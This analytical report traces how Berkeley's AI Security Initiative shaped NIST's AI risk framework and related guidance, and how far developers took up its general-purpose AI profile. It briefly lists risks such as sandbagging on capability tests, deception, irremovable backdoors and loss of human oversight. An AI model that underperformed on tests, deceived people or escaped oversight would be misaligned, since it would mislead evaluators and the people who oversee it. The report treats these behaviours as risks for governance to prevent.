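# The influence and reception of AI standards work at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity

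## The initiative and its advice to NIST, 2021 to early 2023

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in 2015 with money from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. Its AI Security Initiative writes voluntary risk-management guidance for developers of advanced AI. Most of that guidance builds on a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes standards but does not regulate AI companies. The initiative's researchers advised NIST while it drafted the framework, and since 2023 they have published detailed supplements of their own. People disagree about how much this work has changed what governments write or what developers do. Critics object that nobody can enforce the guidance and that it arrives late.

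Jessica Newman directed the initiative during the drafting. Anthony Barrett, a visiting scholar there, was NIST's contact for the group's letters and the lead author of its main early paper. Brandie Nonnecke, who directed the CITRIS Policy Lab, and Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral candidate at the Berkeley AI Research Lab, were regular co-authors from elsewhere on campus. Nada Madkour, who co-wrote the later guidance, was directing the initiative by 2026.

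### The framework and what "voluntary" means

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST asked the public for information in 2021, issued a concept paper that December, circulated two drafts in 2022 and published version 1.0 in January 2023. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) groups its advice into four functions. Govern covers an organization's policies, responsibilities and culture. Map means establishing what a system is for and what could go wrong, Measure means testing and tracking those risks, and Manage means deciding what to do about them. Each function has numbered outcomes. Under Measure 2.7, for instance, an organization evaluates and documents the security and resilience of its AI system. NIST suggests actions for each outcome and lists further reading in an online companion, the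 Playbook.

A profile adapts these general outcomes to one setting, technology or kind of use. NIST gives hiring and fair housing profiles as examples, and it also allows profiles that cut across sectors, such as one on large language models. It prescribes no template and invited outsiders to contribute their own profiles.

The AI RMF does not bind companies. NIST lets each organization decide how much risk to tolerate, subject to existing laws, and concedes that using the framework will not by itself create the right incentives. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, gave two reasons to expect an effect anyway, though neither is evidence that one had occurred. Insurers or courts might treat reasonable use of the framework as part of due care, and regulators sometimes turn voluntary guidance ("soft law") into binding rules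 for an industry.

### Four grades of evidence

Claims of influence in this field rest on evidence of very different strength, and four grades are worth keeping apart.

- Taking part in a process: Berkeley researchers send NIST a letter, and NIST posts it.
- Resemblance between texts: wording from the letter turns up in NIST's next draft.
- Explicit citation: NIST names a Berkeley paper in a list of references.
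- Adoption: an AI developer documents that it used a Berkeley profile in one of its own decisions.

Resemblance is the grade of evidence most likely to mislead. NIST held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts, so it often heard the same request from several people. Some of the ideas were NIST's own to begin with. The commenters were also not always independent of each other. In an online forum for the effective altruism movement, Barrett invited others working on AI safety who were preparing comments on the initial draft to get in touch. A match is more convincing when the wording is unusual, the previous draft lacked it, and nobody else is known to have asked for it.

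### Four submissions

The Berkeley group wrote to NIST at every stage. Newman, Barrett, Nonnecke, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Ifejesu Ogunleye wrote the first submission in September 2021, according to CITRIS's *NIST’s AI risk management framework should address key societal-scale risks*. They asked NIST to broaden its idea of societal-scale issues to include threats to democracy, human rights and public health, along with global catastrophic risks from accidents, misuse or unintended impacts. They also argued that a risk assessment confined to a system's intended uses would miss too much. The group commented on the concept paper in January 2022, according to CITRIS Policy Lab's *National AI Guidance*.

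The third submission, of 28 April 2022, was blunter. In *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) told the agency that its draft did not sufficiently cover AI risks, especially systemic and societal ones. Their main complaint was that the draft had no clear equivalent of a passage in NIST's earlier concept paper about catastrophic risks to society and keeping ever more powerful systems aligned with human aims. They wanted the passage restored because new models such as GPT-3 and PaLM can underlie many applications at once, so a single flaw could cause failures in several critical sectors together. They also cited as precedent NIST's own guide to risk assessment, which already had a rating for a "catastrophic adverse effect".

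The deleted passage probably did not come from Berkeley. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, had sent NIST nearly the same sentences, including the phrase "managing the aggregate risks from low probability, high consequence effects of AI systems". The passage in the concept paper matches Berkeley's April letter perfectly, so a reader who compared only those two documents could easily credit the wrong organization. In its *First Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, the institute also asked NIST to restore the idea. Neither NIST's second draft nor its final version restored the passage to the discussion of the challenges of AI risk management, where the Berkeley group had suggested putting it.

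The last submission, UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), went to NIST on 28 September. Its twenty pages combined praise, line edits and long extracts from the group's own paper for NIST to reuse. Readers can check the line edits against what NIST did next.

### What NIST changed

The table compares five of the September requests with the second draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), dated 18 August, and with the final text.

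| Subject | Second draft, August 2022 | Berkeley request, September 2022 | AI RMF 1.0, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent risks | "Organizations will want to identify and track emergent risks" | "Organizations' risk management efforts will be enhanced by identifying and tracking emergent risks" | The requested wording, verbatim |
| Proof of safety | "Deployed product is demonstrated to be safe" | "The product to be deployed is demonstrated to be safe" | "The AI system to be deployed is demonstrated to be safe" |
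| Misuse | "unexpected or adversarial use" | Add "(or abuse/misuse)" | "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse)" |
| Risks that need a planned response | "the most significant risks" | All "identified risks" | "the AI risks deemed high priority" |
| Stopping development | Development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" | Keep the statement | Kept, with changes |

The evidence that the letter caused the edit on emergent risks is about as strong as a comparison of texts can provide. The letter's odd phrasing was absent from the August draft and appeared word for word in the January version. This edit is also the least consequential of the five, since an organization would do the same thing under either version of the sentence.

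The edit on safety matters more. The Berkeley group worried that the August wording could be read as allowing safety tests to wait until after release. NIST adopted the group's fix and also applied it to the neighboring outcome on validity and reliability, which the group had not requested. The change cleared up an ambiguity but added no new duty, because the second draft already stated that AI systems should be tested before deployment.

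The group proposed the parenthesis on misuse in April, but NIST left the sentence unchanged in August. The group proposed it again, and NIST added it. Schuett and Anderljung (2022), of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, had also asked in April for a "Misuse/Abuse" characteristic, but the placement of the words in that sentence suggests that they came from the Berkeley letters. In a related change to Map 1.1, NIST replaced "intended purpose" with "intended purposes, potentially beneficial uses". The group had argued that the singular was a poor fit for general-purpose models. It had also wanted Map 1.1 or Map 5.1 to state clearly that misuse cases should be identified, but neither outcome mentions them.

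The group argued that an organization should choose what to do about each risk it has found, even if it chooses to accept the risk, and that several lesser risks may be cheap to fix together. NIST turned down this request and kept the final text focused on high-priority risks. It partly accepted the group's advice on measurement, and the final text has organizations start with the most significant risks instead of measuring only those.

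The statement about stopping development is the strongest thing NIST wrote on catastrophic risk, and it is easy to credit to outside advocates without enough care. Under the final version, if a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", for example because catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should cease "in a safe manner until risks ...".

The statement was already in the second draft almost six weeks before the September letter, so the letter cannot have caused NIST to add it. The Berkeley group only asked NIST to keep it.

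Berkeley's April comments are a more plausible influence. The initial draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), dated 17 March, already raised the question of "whether an AI system should be designed, developed, or deployed at all" where risks are unacceptable. Barrett and colleagues asked NIST to keep and expand this passage to encourage organizations to consider avoiding such systems entirely. By August, NIST had turned the question into advice to stop. But the Future of Life Institute, in its own comments on the initial draft, had asked for clear guidance on when an organization ought to stop development or refrain from deployment, which is closer to what NIST went on to write. Schuett and Anderljung made the broader request for more emphasis on catastrophic risks, and Chaudhari (2022), in *NIST’s Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact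 Risks*, summarized a similar comment sent to NIST. NIST most likely strengthened its own idea with encouragement from several sources, including Berkeley, but the texts do not show how much Berkeley contributed.

Berkeley had not requested NIST's last revisions to the statement either. The August version applied to "some cases" of the "highest risk", until risks were "mitigated". NIST changed "mitigated" to "managed", which is arguably looser because its options for responding to a risk include transferring or accepting it. Each organization also judges for itself which risks are unacceptable, unless a law or an industry rule does so.

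### The taxonomy of trustworthiness

NIST's initial draft divided the qualities of trustworthy AI into technical characteristics, socio-technical characteristics and guiding principles. In their April letter, Barrett and colleagues replied that all the qualities were socio-technical, because people have to use judgment in choosing any metric or threshold, and that the categories were perhaps "simply not helpful". They also argued that NIST's list was incomplete, citing a second line of work at the center, a forthcoming study on properties of trustworthiness.

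NIST dropped the division in its second draft and applied its remark about human judgment to every characteristic. The final text describes all the characteristics as socio-technical. This closely matches the April letter, though again the resemblance alone does not show that the letter influenced NIST.

Newman published the finished study in January 2023 as *A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence*. It lists 150 properties, grouped under NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and an eighth heading for responsible practice and use. It also links the properties to stages in a system's life and to parts of the AI RMF, and a developer could use it as a list of questions to ask at each stage. NIST released the AI RMF the same month, too early to draw on the published version, and does not cite the taxonomy in it. Any effect on the framework would have had to come through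 the earlier research and the April letter.

### Drafting for NIST: catastrophic risk and the Playbook

*Actionable Guidance*, first posted in June 2022, was a more ambitious attempt to shape the framework. It provided draft text for detailed advice on catastrophic risk, on the assumption that NIST might lack the resources to write it. It was limited to small, clear pieces that NIST could adopt one at a time, that were compatible with the risk processes businesses already run, and that were likely to hold up for ten years.

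For version 1.0 they offered guidance on four matters. Developers should look for unintended uses and misuses of a system, include catastrophic-risk factors when they assess its impact, identify and reduce harms to human rights, and report what they find. The part on catastrophe adapts a scale from NIST's existing guide to risk assessment, which rates how bad an event would be. The authors added a list of factors that could make the consequences severe or catastrophic for a whole society. As they set them out for NIST in the September letter from UC Berkeley, these include:

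- the same failure striking several kinds of critical infrastructure or essential services
- bias that affects a large fraction of a population in the same way
- many high-impact uses or misuses beyond the intended one, as with a general-purpose model
- a capacity to improve AI systems recursively, for example by generating code
- badly specified goals, such as a short-term metric standing in for a long-term aim.

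A developer would list a system's uses and misuses, check each against the factors, rate the possible impact, and consider the rating when deciding whether to go ahead.

Little of this reached the framework. Barrett and colleagues revised the paper in February 2023, a month after version 1.0 came out, and wrote that NIST had so far treated large-scale and catastrophic risks more as challenges than as subjects for detailed guidance. They had an interest in asking for more, but the framework's text supports their claim. Its Map outcomes call for estimates of likelihood and magnitude but provide no scale for rating a societal catastrophe.

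NIST cited the group in the draft Playbook that accompanied the August 2022 text, listing *Actionable Guidance* as a reference for Map 5.2, the outcome on the likelihood and magnitude of impacts. The evidence is the September letter, in which the group thanked NIST for the listing and asked it to add further references under Map 1.1, Map 5.1 and Govern 4.2 and to insert whole passages from the paper. There is little reason to doubt the letter on this point, since it went to the agency that had compiled the list.

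In the final framework, NIST moved likelihood and magnitude from Map 5.2 to Map 5.1. The February 2023 revision of the paper opens with a note for readers who come from a reference under Map 1.1 or Map 5.1, which suggests the authors expected the listing to carry over.

This explicit citation is stronger evidence of influence than any of the matching phrases, but it is still modest evidence. NIST's basic condition for including a resource was that it be publicly available online, and Playbook users can ignore the references. The listing shows that NIST knew of the paper and thought it relevant to rating impacts, but not whether any developer read it.

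For later versions of the framework, the authors had made a larger recommendation, that NIST issue a profile for "cutting-edge, increasingly multi-purpose or general-purpose AI". They sketched examples of what it might contain under each of the four functions. Version 1.0 did not include one, and the initiative published its own later in 2023.

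## The profile for general-purpose AI in official guidance, 2023 to 2025

The initiative published its general-purpose AI profile in November 2023 and revised it in January 2025. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, version 1.1 (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), is mainly for the few organizations that develop the largest and most capable foundation models. A foundation model learns from broad data, and developers can adapt it to many tasks. The profile's examples include GPT-4 and Claude 3.

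The profile applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download, as well as closed ones. It also applies to models that a company never releases, since people inside the company could still misuse them. Businesses that build products on someone else's model would need only part of the guidance, and generally not the expensive parts. The profile does not cover small, single-purpose systems.

### How the profile works

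Barrett and colleagues go through the AI RMF outcome by outcome. For most outcomes, they add advice specific to general-purpose models, list further reading, and reproduce the passages from NIST's Playbook that they consider most valuable. For Map 1.4, on the business value of a system, they add nothing to NIST's guidance. They use "should" for recommendations and "can" for possibilities, and they set no requirements.

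Nine high-priority steps make up the minimum that the authors expect from anyone using the profile. In rough order of use, a developer would:

- take on the risk work that it is better placed to do than other companies in the supply chain (Govern 2.1)
- identify foreseeable uses and misuses, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons (Map 1.1)
- check whether the model could lead to severe or catastrophic harm (Map 5.1)
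- set thresholds for unacceptable risk (Map 1.5)
- have red teams attack the model to find dangerous capabilities and weaknesses (Measure 1.1)
- keep track of important risks that nobody can yet measure (Measure 1.1 and 3.2)
- put controls in place throughout the model's life (Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4)
- report the risks to regulators, users, affected communities and other developers (Govern 4.2)
- update all of this for each major go/no-go decision (Manage 1.1).

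The go/no-go decisions come before major investments in development as well as before release. Barrett and colleagues also recommend scaling a model up in increments and testing it after each one, so that a developer has several chances to stop. They want some red teams to be independent enough of the development team to be fairly unbiased.

The profile's advice on releasing model weights, under Manage 2.4, is among its most demanding. A developer that releases the weights cannot later shut down the systems that other people build with them. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend a staged release, in which the developer first offers the model through a closed or controlled service, waits to see whether substantial harms emerge, and publishes the weights only once it is confident that it can manage the risks. They recommend the longest and deepest evaluation for the largest models. The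 profile does not specify how long the wait should be or how much confidence is enough.

In *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI)*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (February 2024) told the agency that they had spent over a year developing and testing version 1.0 of the profile, with feedback from more than 100 people. Organizations that develop large models were among those who commented on drafts. Commenting did not commit them to following the profile, but it gave them a chance to tell the initiative what was impractical.

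Some of the practices in the profile came from companies. OpenAI listed possible misuses of GPT-2 when it announced the model in 2019. DeepMind discussed misuse and safety risks when it announced Gopher and Gato, and Hugging Face and the BigScience project released BLOOM under a license that prohibits certain uses. Barrett and colleagues cite these as examples they built on. So when a developer's practice matches the profile, the initiative may have learned it from the industry.

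### One step in detail: thresholds for unacceptable risk

Map 1.5 shows how much the profile adds to NIST's text. NIST's outcome is that "organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented". A company could meet it by documenting a tolerance for almost any risk. NIST's Playbook also suggests that an organization identify a maximum tolerance above which it will not deploy a system, but the organization still chooses the maximum.

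Barrett and colleagues narrow that choice by recommending policies that prevent any risk with a substantial probability of significant, severe or catastrophic outcomes, if the developer has not adequately mitigated it. They also argue that a threshold should reflect widely recognized ideas of what is unacceptable to users, affected communities and society, not only the developer's own appetite for risk. The threshold can be a number, a description or both.

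This step, one of the profile's nine minimum steps, also includes NIST's statement that development and deployment should cease while risks are unacceptable. In the AI RMF, the statement appears in a general discussion of risk, outside the numbered outcomes, so an organization using the outcomes as a checklist could miss it.

The profile adds two more things that NIST's one-line outcome lacks. The first is an example of a threshold. A developer would not build or deploy an AI agent capable of causing physical or psychological harm, for instance through advanced deception, if there was a substantial chance that it would not follow human intentions and nobody could adequately prevent or detect this. The second is a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the threshold, like those safety engineers use in other fields. It is mainly for frontier models, whose properties may surprise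 their developers.

This is far more specific than NIST's version about which outcomes to prevent. It is much less specific about how much risk is acceptable. Map 1.5 in the profile gives no probability or scale of harm. Each developer decides what is "substantial" and what is "adequately" mitigated, so two companies could follow the guidance in good faith and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

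### What version 1.1 changed

The second version appeared fourteen months after the first. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* describes it as the first annual update. The new version kept the basic structure but changed most references to general-purpose AI "systems" to "models", to make clear that its main audience was the companies that train them.

They also expanded the discussion of several risks: manipulation and deception, situational awareness, labor market disruption, backdoors that may be impossible to remove from a model, and sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test for dangerous capabilities. They added resources on red-teaming, training data audits, and the protection of model weights, and listed AI agents among the subjects for future versions.

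The new version came with a quick guide. The retrospective tests of the guidance on existing models and the tables mapping it to standards and laws became separate documents.

Policy changes made parts of the text out of date almost immediately. Barrett and colleagues finished it before President Biden's executive order on AI was revoked on 20 January 2025, so its advice on legal requirements includes reporting duties under that order. They also finished it before the European Union had a final code of practice for general-purpose AI.

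The change that bears most directly on the question of influence is the addition of material from NIST's own profile for generative AI.

### NIST's profile for generative AI

The executive order, issued in October 2023, directed NIST to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. The Berkeley group had been requesting something close to this since 2022 and had just published a finished example. The group responded to NIST's public request for information on 1 February 2024 and offered version 1.0 as a resource for the companion.

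Most of the letter dealt with other subjects. Barrett and colleagues wrote that they would concentrate on issues that had received little attention in NIST's Generative AI Public Working Group, an open forum to which they had already contributed. They argued for staged release before publishing model weights. They also argued that standards aimed only at end uses would leave out problems that the original developer is best placed to fix, and cited Newman's taxonomy of trustworthiness to support acting early in design. They warned that watermarks and labels would do little to stop sexual deepfakes, and called for content moderation and criminal penalties.

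NIST published the companion, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, in July 2024 as AI 600-1. Its reference list includes no Berkeley profile and no paper from the initiative, although NIST had the group's letter for almost six months before publication. The list does include work from other outside organizations, among them RAND, Brookings, the Partnership on AI and an industry association.

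NIST could have used ideas from the profile without citing it, because the agency credits the working group and public comments collectively and does not trace particular suggestions to particular people. But the documents establish only that the Berkeley group took part, which is the weakest grade of evidence.

Differences in scope may explain part of the result. NIST limited the working group to governance, the provenance of content, testing before deployment, and the disclosure of incidents. Most of NIST's suggested actions fall within those four subjects, while the Berkeley letter deliberately addressed others. NIST also restricted AI 600-1 to risks with existing empirical evidence and set aside "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. The document's twelve risk categories include false outputs, privacy, bias and help with chemical or biological weapons, but not loss of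 control of an AI system. The Berkeley researchers consider loss of control a possible cause of catastrophe and want developers to track important risks even before anyone can measure them.

The documented borrowing was by Berkeley from NIST. In version 1.1, Barrett and colleagues copied actions from AI 600-1 into their own guidance, mostly word for word, in italics and with credit to NIST. Under Govern 1.3, for example, they included NIST's advice to set minimum thresholds for approving deployment, periodically evaluate whether a model could assist with weapons or cyberattacks, and plan for halting a system that poses unacceptable risk. These actions overlap heavily with Berkeley's own high-priority steps.

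Many passages in version 1.1 match AI 600-1, and these matches show NIST's influence on Berkeley. A fair test of Berkeley's influence on NIST would have to use version 1.0, which predates AI 600-1. Even then, a match would be hard to interpret because many people contributed to the working group.

In AI 600-1, NIST revised a phrase from the AI RMF that the Berkeley group had cared about a great deal. The AI RMF counts risk as unacceptable when "catastrophic risks are present". The corresponding phrase in AI 600-1, as Barrett and colleagues quote it, is "large-scale risks could occur". The new phrase drops the word "catastrophic" but arguably covers more cases, since a risk that could occur need not be present yet.

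### A citation that NIST dropped

NIST did cite the initiative in a second document from the same month. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, released the first draft of AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), which gives voluntary guidance on the deliberate misuse of powerful foundation models. Of its 50 notes, only note 23 refers to Berkeley. It cites a 2024 paper by Barrett and others, *Benchmark Early and Red Team Often*, but not the profile.

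The citation supports NIST's suggestion that developers consider starting with cheaper automated tests on easier tasks, because accurate tests of dangerous capabilities can be expensive. If a model fails the easy tasks, it probably lacks the more difficult capability too. If it succeeds, or the result is unclear, the developer moves on to the expensive test. As its title suggests, the Berkeley paper is about combining cheap benchmarks with red-teaming in this way. NIST cited it and two benchmark datasets as sources for the cheaper kind of test. Because the citation supports substantive advice, it is better evidence of influence than anything in AI 600-1.

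NIST dropped the citation to the Berkeley paper in the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). None of that draft's 111 notes cites a Berkeley profile or a paper from the initiative. Of the three works in note 23 of the first draft, only a dataset of hacking challenges remains, now in a new appendix on cyber misuse. NIST had revised the draft after comments from more than 70 experts, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The removal of another work from the same note suggests that NIST cut the Berkeley paper in a general rewrite rather than singling it out, but this is a guess.

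In note 110 of the second draft, NIST cites a 2022 paper on AI and cybersecurity co-written by Krystal Jackson, a co-author of version 1.1. She wrote it for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, so the citation is not evidence of the influence of Berkeley's standards work.

Several ideas in the first draft resemble Berkeley's advice. NIST suggests giving a model to a limited audience and then gradually widening access, points out that a developer has few options once a model's weights are public, and recommends setting thresholds for unacceptable risk. It cites one paper for each point, with Irene Solaiman, Sayash Kapoor and Leonie Koessler as the respective lead or sole authors. Barrett and colleagues also refer readers to Solaiman and Kapoor on releasing model weights, so shared sources explain the resemblance at least as well as Berkeley's influence does.

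NIST also recommends considering a "margin of safety" between the estimated risk and what the organization will tolerate. Berkeley's profile uses the same phrase, but the phrase is so common in engineering that the match is weak evidence of influence.

Version 1.1 of the profile, released in January 2025, lists the first draft of AI 800-1 as a resource on collecting outside feedback. NIST released its second draft that same month, without the Berkeley citation.

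### Europe and international bodies

The initiative has put considerable work into connecting its guidance to European law. The mapping document for version 1.1 links the profile's steps to the EU AI Act and to ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on managing AI risk. It also covers the voluntary promises AI companies made in the White House commitments of 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024. In the profile itself, Barrett and colleagues point developers to Article 53 of the Act, which sets duties for all providers of general-purpose models, and to Article 55, which adds duties for models with "systemic risk". Their definitions closely follow the Act's but also include models used only for research.

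A company that already follows the profile could use the mapping to see which of its practices are relevant to a given article of the Act, which may be a good reason to use the profile. But the mapping is Berkeley's own interpretation of the Act and is not evidence that any European institution has read or endorsed the profile. A citation in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how providers can meet their duties under the Act, would be such evidence. Version 1.1 was published too early to include a mapping to the final code.

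The profile also refers to the work of other organizations. Barrett and colleagues recommend the OECD's system for classifying AI, but note that its one example of a general-purpose model, GPT-3, covers only a single use. They suggest that developers consider joining the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about incidents. They say their advice on staged release is consistent with guidance from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with members from industry and civil society. They also list the interim edition of what became the International AI Safety Report among alternative ways to classify risks. The 2026 edition of that report names Newman among its contributors, though this is not evidence that the report cites the profile.

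The table separates these kinds of evidence. "Not checked" means that the question of citation remains open.

| Document | Date | Kind of evidence | What was found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley's response to NIST's request for information | February 2024 | Taking part | The group offered version 1.0 for NIST's work on generative AI |
| NIST AI 600-1 | July 2024 | Reference list | No Berkeley profile or paper |
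| NIST AI 800-1, first draft | July 2024 | Explicit citation | One Berkeley paper, in note 23; no profile |
| NIST AI 800-1, second draft | January 2025 | Notes | No Berkeley profile or paper in 111 notes |
| General-purpose AI profile, version 1.1 | January 2025 | Berkeley's use of others' work | Actions copied from AI 600-1; AI 800-1 listed as a resource |
| Berkeley's mapping document | January 2025 | Berkeley's own interpretation | Links to the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 23894 and company commitments |
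| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: drafts, final text, participants | 2024 to 2025 | Citation or taking part | Not checked |
| Work by ISO, the OECD, the Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI | 2023 to 2025 | Citation | Not checked |
| International AI Safety Report | 2026 | Taking part | Newman named as a contributor; citations not checked |

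## Use by developers and the lack of enforcement, 2023 to 2026

A developer could use the general-purpose AI profile even if no official body cited it. Evidence of this would appear in the company's safety framework or in a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's tests and risks. A search found no such evidence, but it covered only one company's safety policy in full and the results of a general web search.

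Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Anthropic does not mention Berkeley, the profile or NIST in it. The company names some outside work, such as RAND's security levels for model weights, so it has no general rule against crediting others. But the policy contains few references of any kind, and Anthropic's staff could have used the profile without saying so.

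The search did not cover the frameworks or system cards of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI or NVIDIA, so the question remains open for those companies. It also left out Anthropic's system cards and the separate framework that Anthropic publishes to comply with California law.

Companies do some of the things that the profile recommends. One of its minimum steps is to check the risks at each major go/no-go decision. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) scored five developers on whether they had defined protocols for such decisions. Anthropic and Meta got 75%, OpenAI and Google DeepMind 50%, and xAI 10%. The institute used its own criteria, and a large company needs some procedure for launching a product with or without a recommendation from Berkeley, so the scores show at most that the companies' practices resemble the profile's recommendations.

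### The retrospective tests

*Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023) describes how the initiative applied version 1.0 of its guidance to OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. Using only public information, the researchers rated the fulfillment of each step for each model as high, medium or low, or as unclear if they found too little information. Appendix 4 of version 1.0 gives their reasons for each rating. For version 1.1, they tested the guidance on newer models.

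Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that the test was limited. They were outsiders working from public information, and they applied the guidance after the models were built, whereas a developer would apply it during development. They offered the results to illustrate what the steps mean for real systems.

The results cannot show adoption because all four companies released their models between March and July 2023, before the initiative published version 1.0 that November. Some developers had commented on drafts, so the drafts may have influenced them, but a high rating most likely reflects something the company would have done anyway.

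Relying on public information also makes some steps much easier to rate than others. An outsider can check a system card to see whether the company reported its red-teaming results. But companies make go/no-go decisions internally, and outsiders learn about them only if the company discloses them. A careful developer that publishes little could therefore get worse ratings than a less careful one that documents everything it does.

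### What the profile owes to the industry

The test is also partly circular, because the initiative drew some of the guidance from practices that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind already used. Barrett and colleagues think OpenAI's 2019 list of possible misuses of GPT-2 informed its later rules on what customers could build with GPT-3.

Identifying foreseeable misuses then became one of the profile's nine minimum steps, and the initiative rated GPT-4 against it. A high rating on that step would partly show that OpenAI's practices in 2023 resembled those it had in 2019. The same problem affects PaLM 2, since Google owns DeepMind.

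Drawing on companies' existing practices isn't a defect in the guidance. Standards often take the better practices of a few companies and recommend them to everyone else, which could help a developer that has fallen behind. Barrett and colleagues also disclose that they relied on published literature, demonstrated industry practice, feedback and, in the end, their own judgment. They call the state of best practice "relatively nascent". But a newer developer that starts listing possible misuses before a release may have learned to do so directly from OpenAI rather than from the guidance.

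### The objection that nobody can enforce it

The usual objection to voluntary AI standards is that a company can ignore them, or drop them once they become expensive. The critics discussed here raise this objection against companies' own policies or self-regulation in general, not against the Berkeley profile specifically.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the published frameworks of twelve developers with established risk-management practices. The median score was 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use at any of its peers would have scored 54%. The companies wrote these frameworks themselves and still left out most of what the assessors were looking for, including practices their competitors had adopted. There is little reason to expect them to adopt stricter guidance from a university without pressure to do so.

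Developers can change their voluntary commitments, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

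Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company still has some conditional promises in place. For instance, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

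Anthropic's reasoning applies at least as strongly to the Berkeley profile, whose threshold step would have a developer stop when a risk is unacceptable, even if its rivals continue. A company that has withdrawn a similar promise of its own is unlikely to make one to Berkeley. Anthropic would prefer third parties to govern all the relevant developers, deciding which must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

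Barrett and colleagues at Berkeley had reached a similar conclusion in 2023. Writing shortly after the leadership crisis at OpenAI that November, they took it as a sign of how fragile voluntary commitments are when they depend on executives. They described writing standards as "just a first step" and wanted the standards to include criteria for unacceptable risk. They also wanted developers to have a legal duty to follow the standards, and regulators to have enough authority and money to enforce that duty.

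Their policy brief from the same year, addressed to American and European policymakers, called for required adherence to appropriate standards, sufficient evaluation before release, and penalties for companies that do not comply, according to CITRIS's *Nonnecke co-authors policy brief on AI risk management standards*. Barrett and colleagues also cited two bills as promising examples, the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act and the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, neither of which Congress passed.

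Barrett and colleagues agree with the critics that voluntary guidance is not enough. In version 1.1, they present the profile as part of the "soft law" that developers have incentives to follow and that regulators can consider when they write binding rules.

### Who should decide what is intolerable

The initiative made its most detailed case for regulation in a paper on risk thresholds. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union said they would also work on thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advised both groups on how to set these thresholds.

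They argue that industry self-regulation has proved inadequate and that companies should not set risk tolerances alone, partly because people differ in how much harm they can bear. Infrastructure damage that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic in a poorer one. They want researchers and civil society to assess how severe large-scale harms are, regulators to set the acceptable level, and developers to keep their models below it. They also cite a 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues in which between 51% and 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds.

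Raman and colleagues recommend an "affirmative safety" approach, in which a developer has to present evidence that its model is safe, so a regulator does not have to wait for a failure. This only works if the government employs people who can check the evidence, and Raman and colleagues say states would need to build that capacity.

The paper proposes thresholds in eight areas, including cyberattacks, loss of human oversight, deception and discrimination. A model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than existing sources such as technical manuals and the scientific literature. Evaluators could test this by comparing how well people do with and without the model. If the confidence interval for the difference overlaps the threshold, they should run a larger study.

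Raman and colleagues also recommend acting when the increase in risk is "substantial", before it becomes "severe", to leave a margin of safety. For models whose weights will be public, they suggest a threshold as low as halfway to human-expert level, because safeguards on such models are easy to remove.

This goes further than the profile, which leaves "substantial" undefined, but the new definition, "something greater than detectable", is still loose. Raman and colleagues give examples of how to make a threshold more precise, but write x% and y% in place of numbers. They say they are not drawing red lines and would rather have "good, not perfect" thresholds than wait for better data. A regulator could use the paper as a template but would have to make the hardest choices itself, including what the numbers should be.

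Those choices were still open well after the paper came out. In August 2025, Schuett, Choi and colleagues reported in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it remained unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which links to the Berkeley paper, offers a way to turn concerns about cyberattacks into measurable indicators but does not propose a single definitive threshold.

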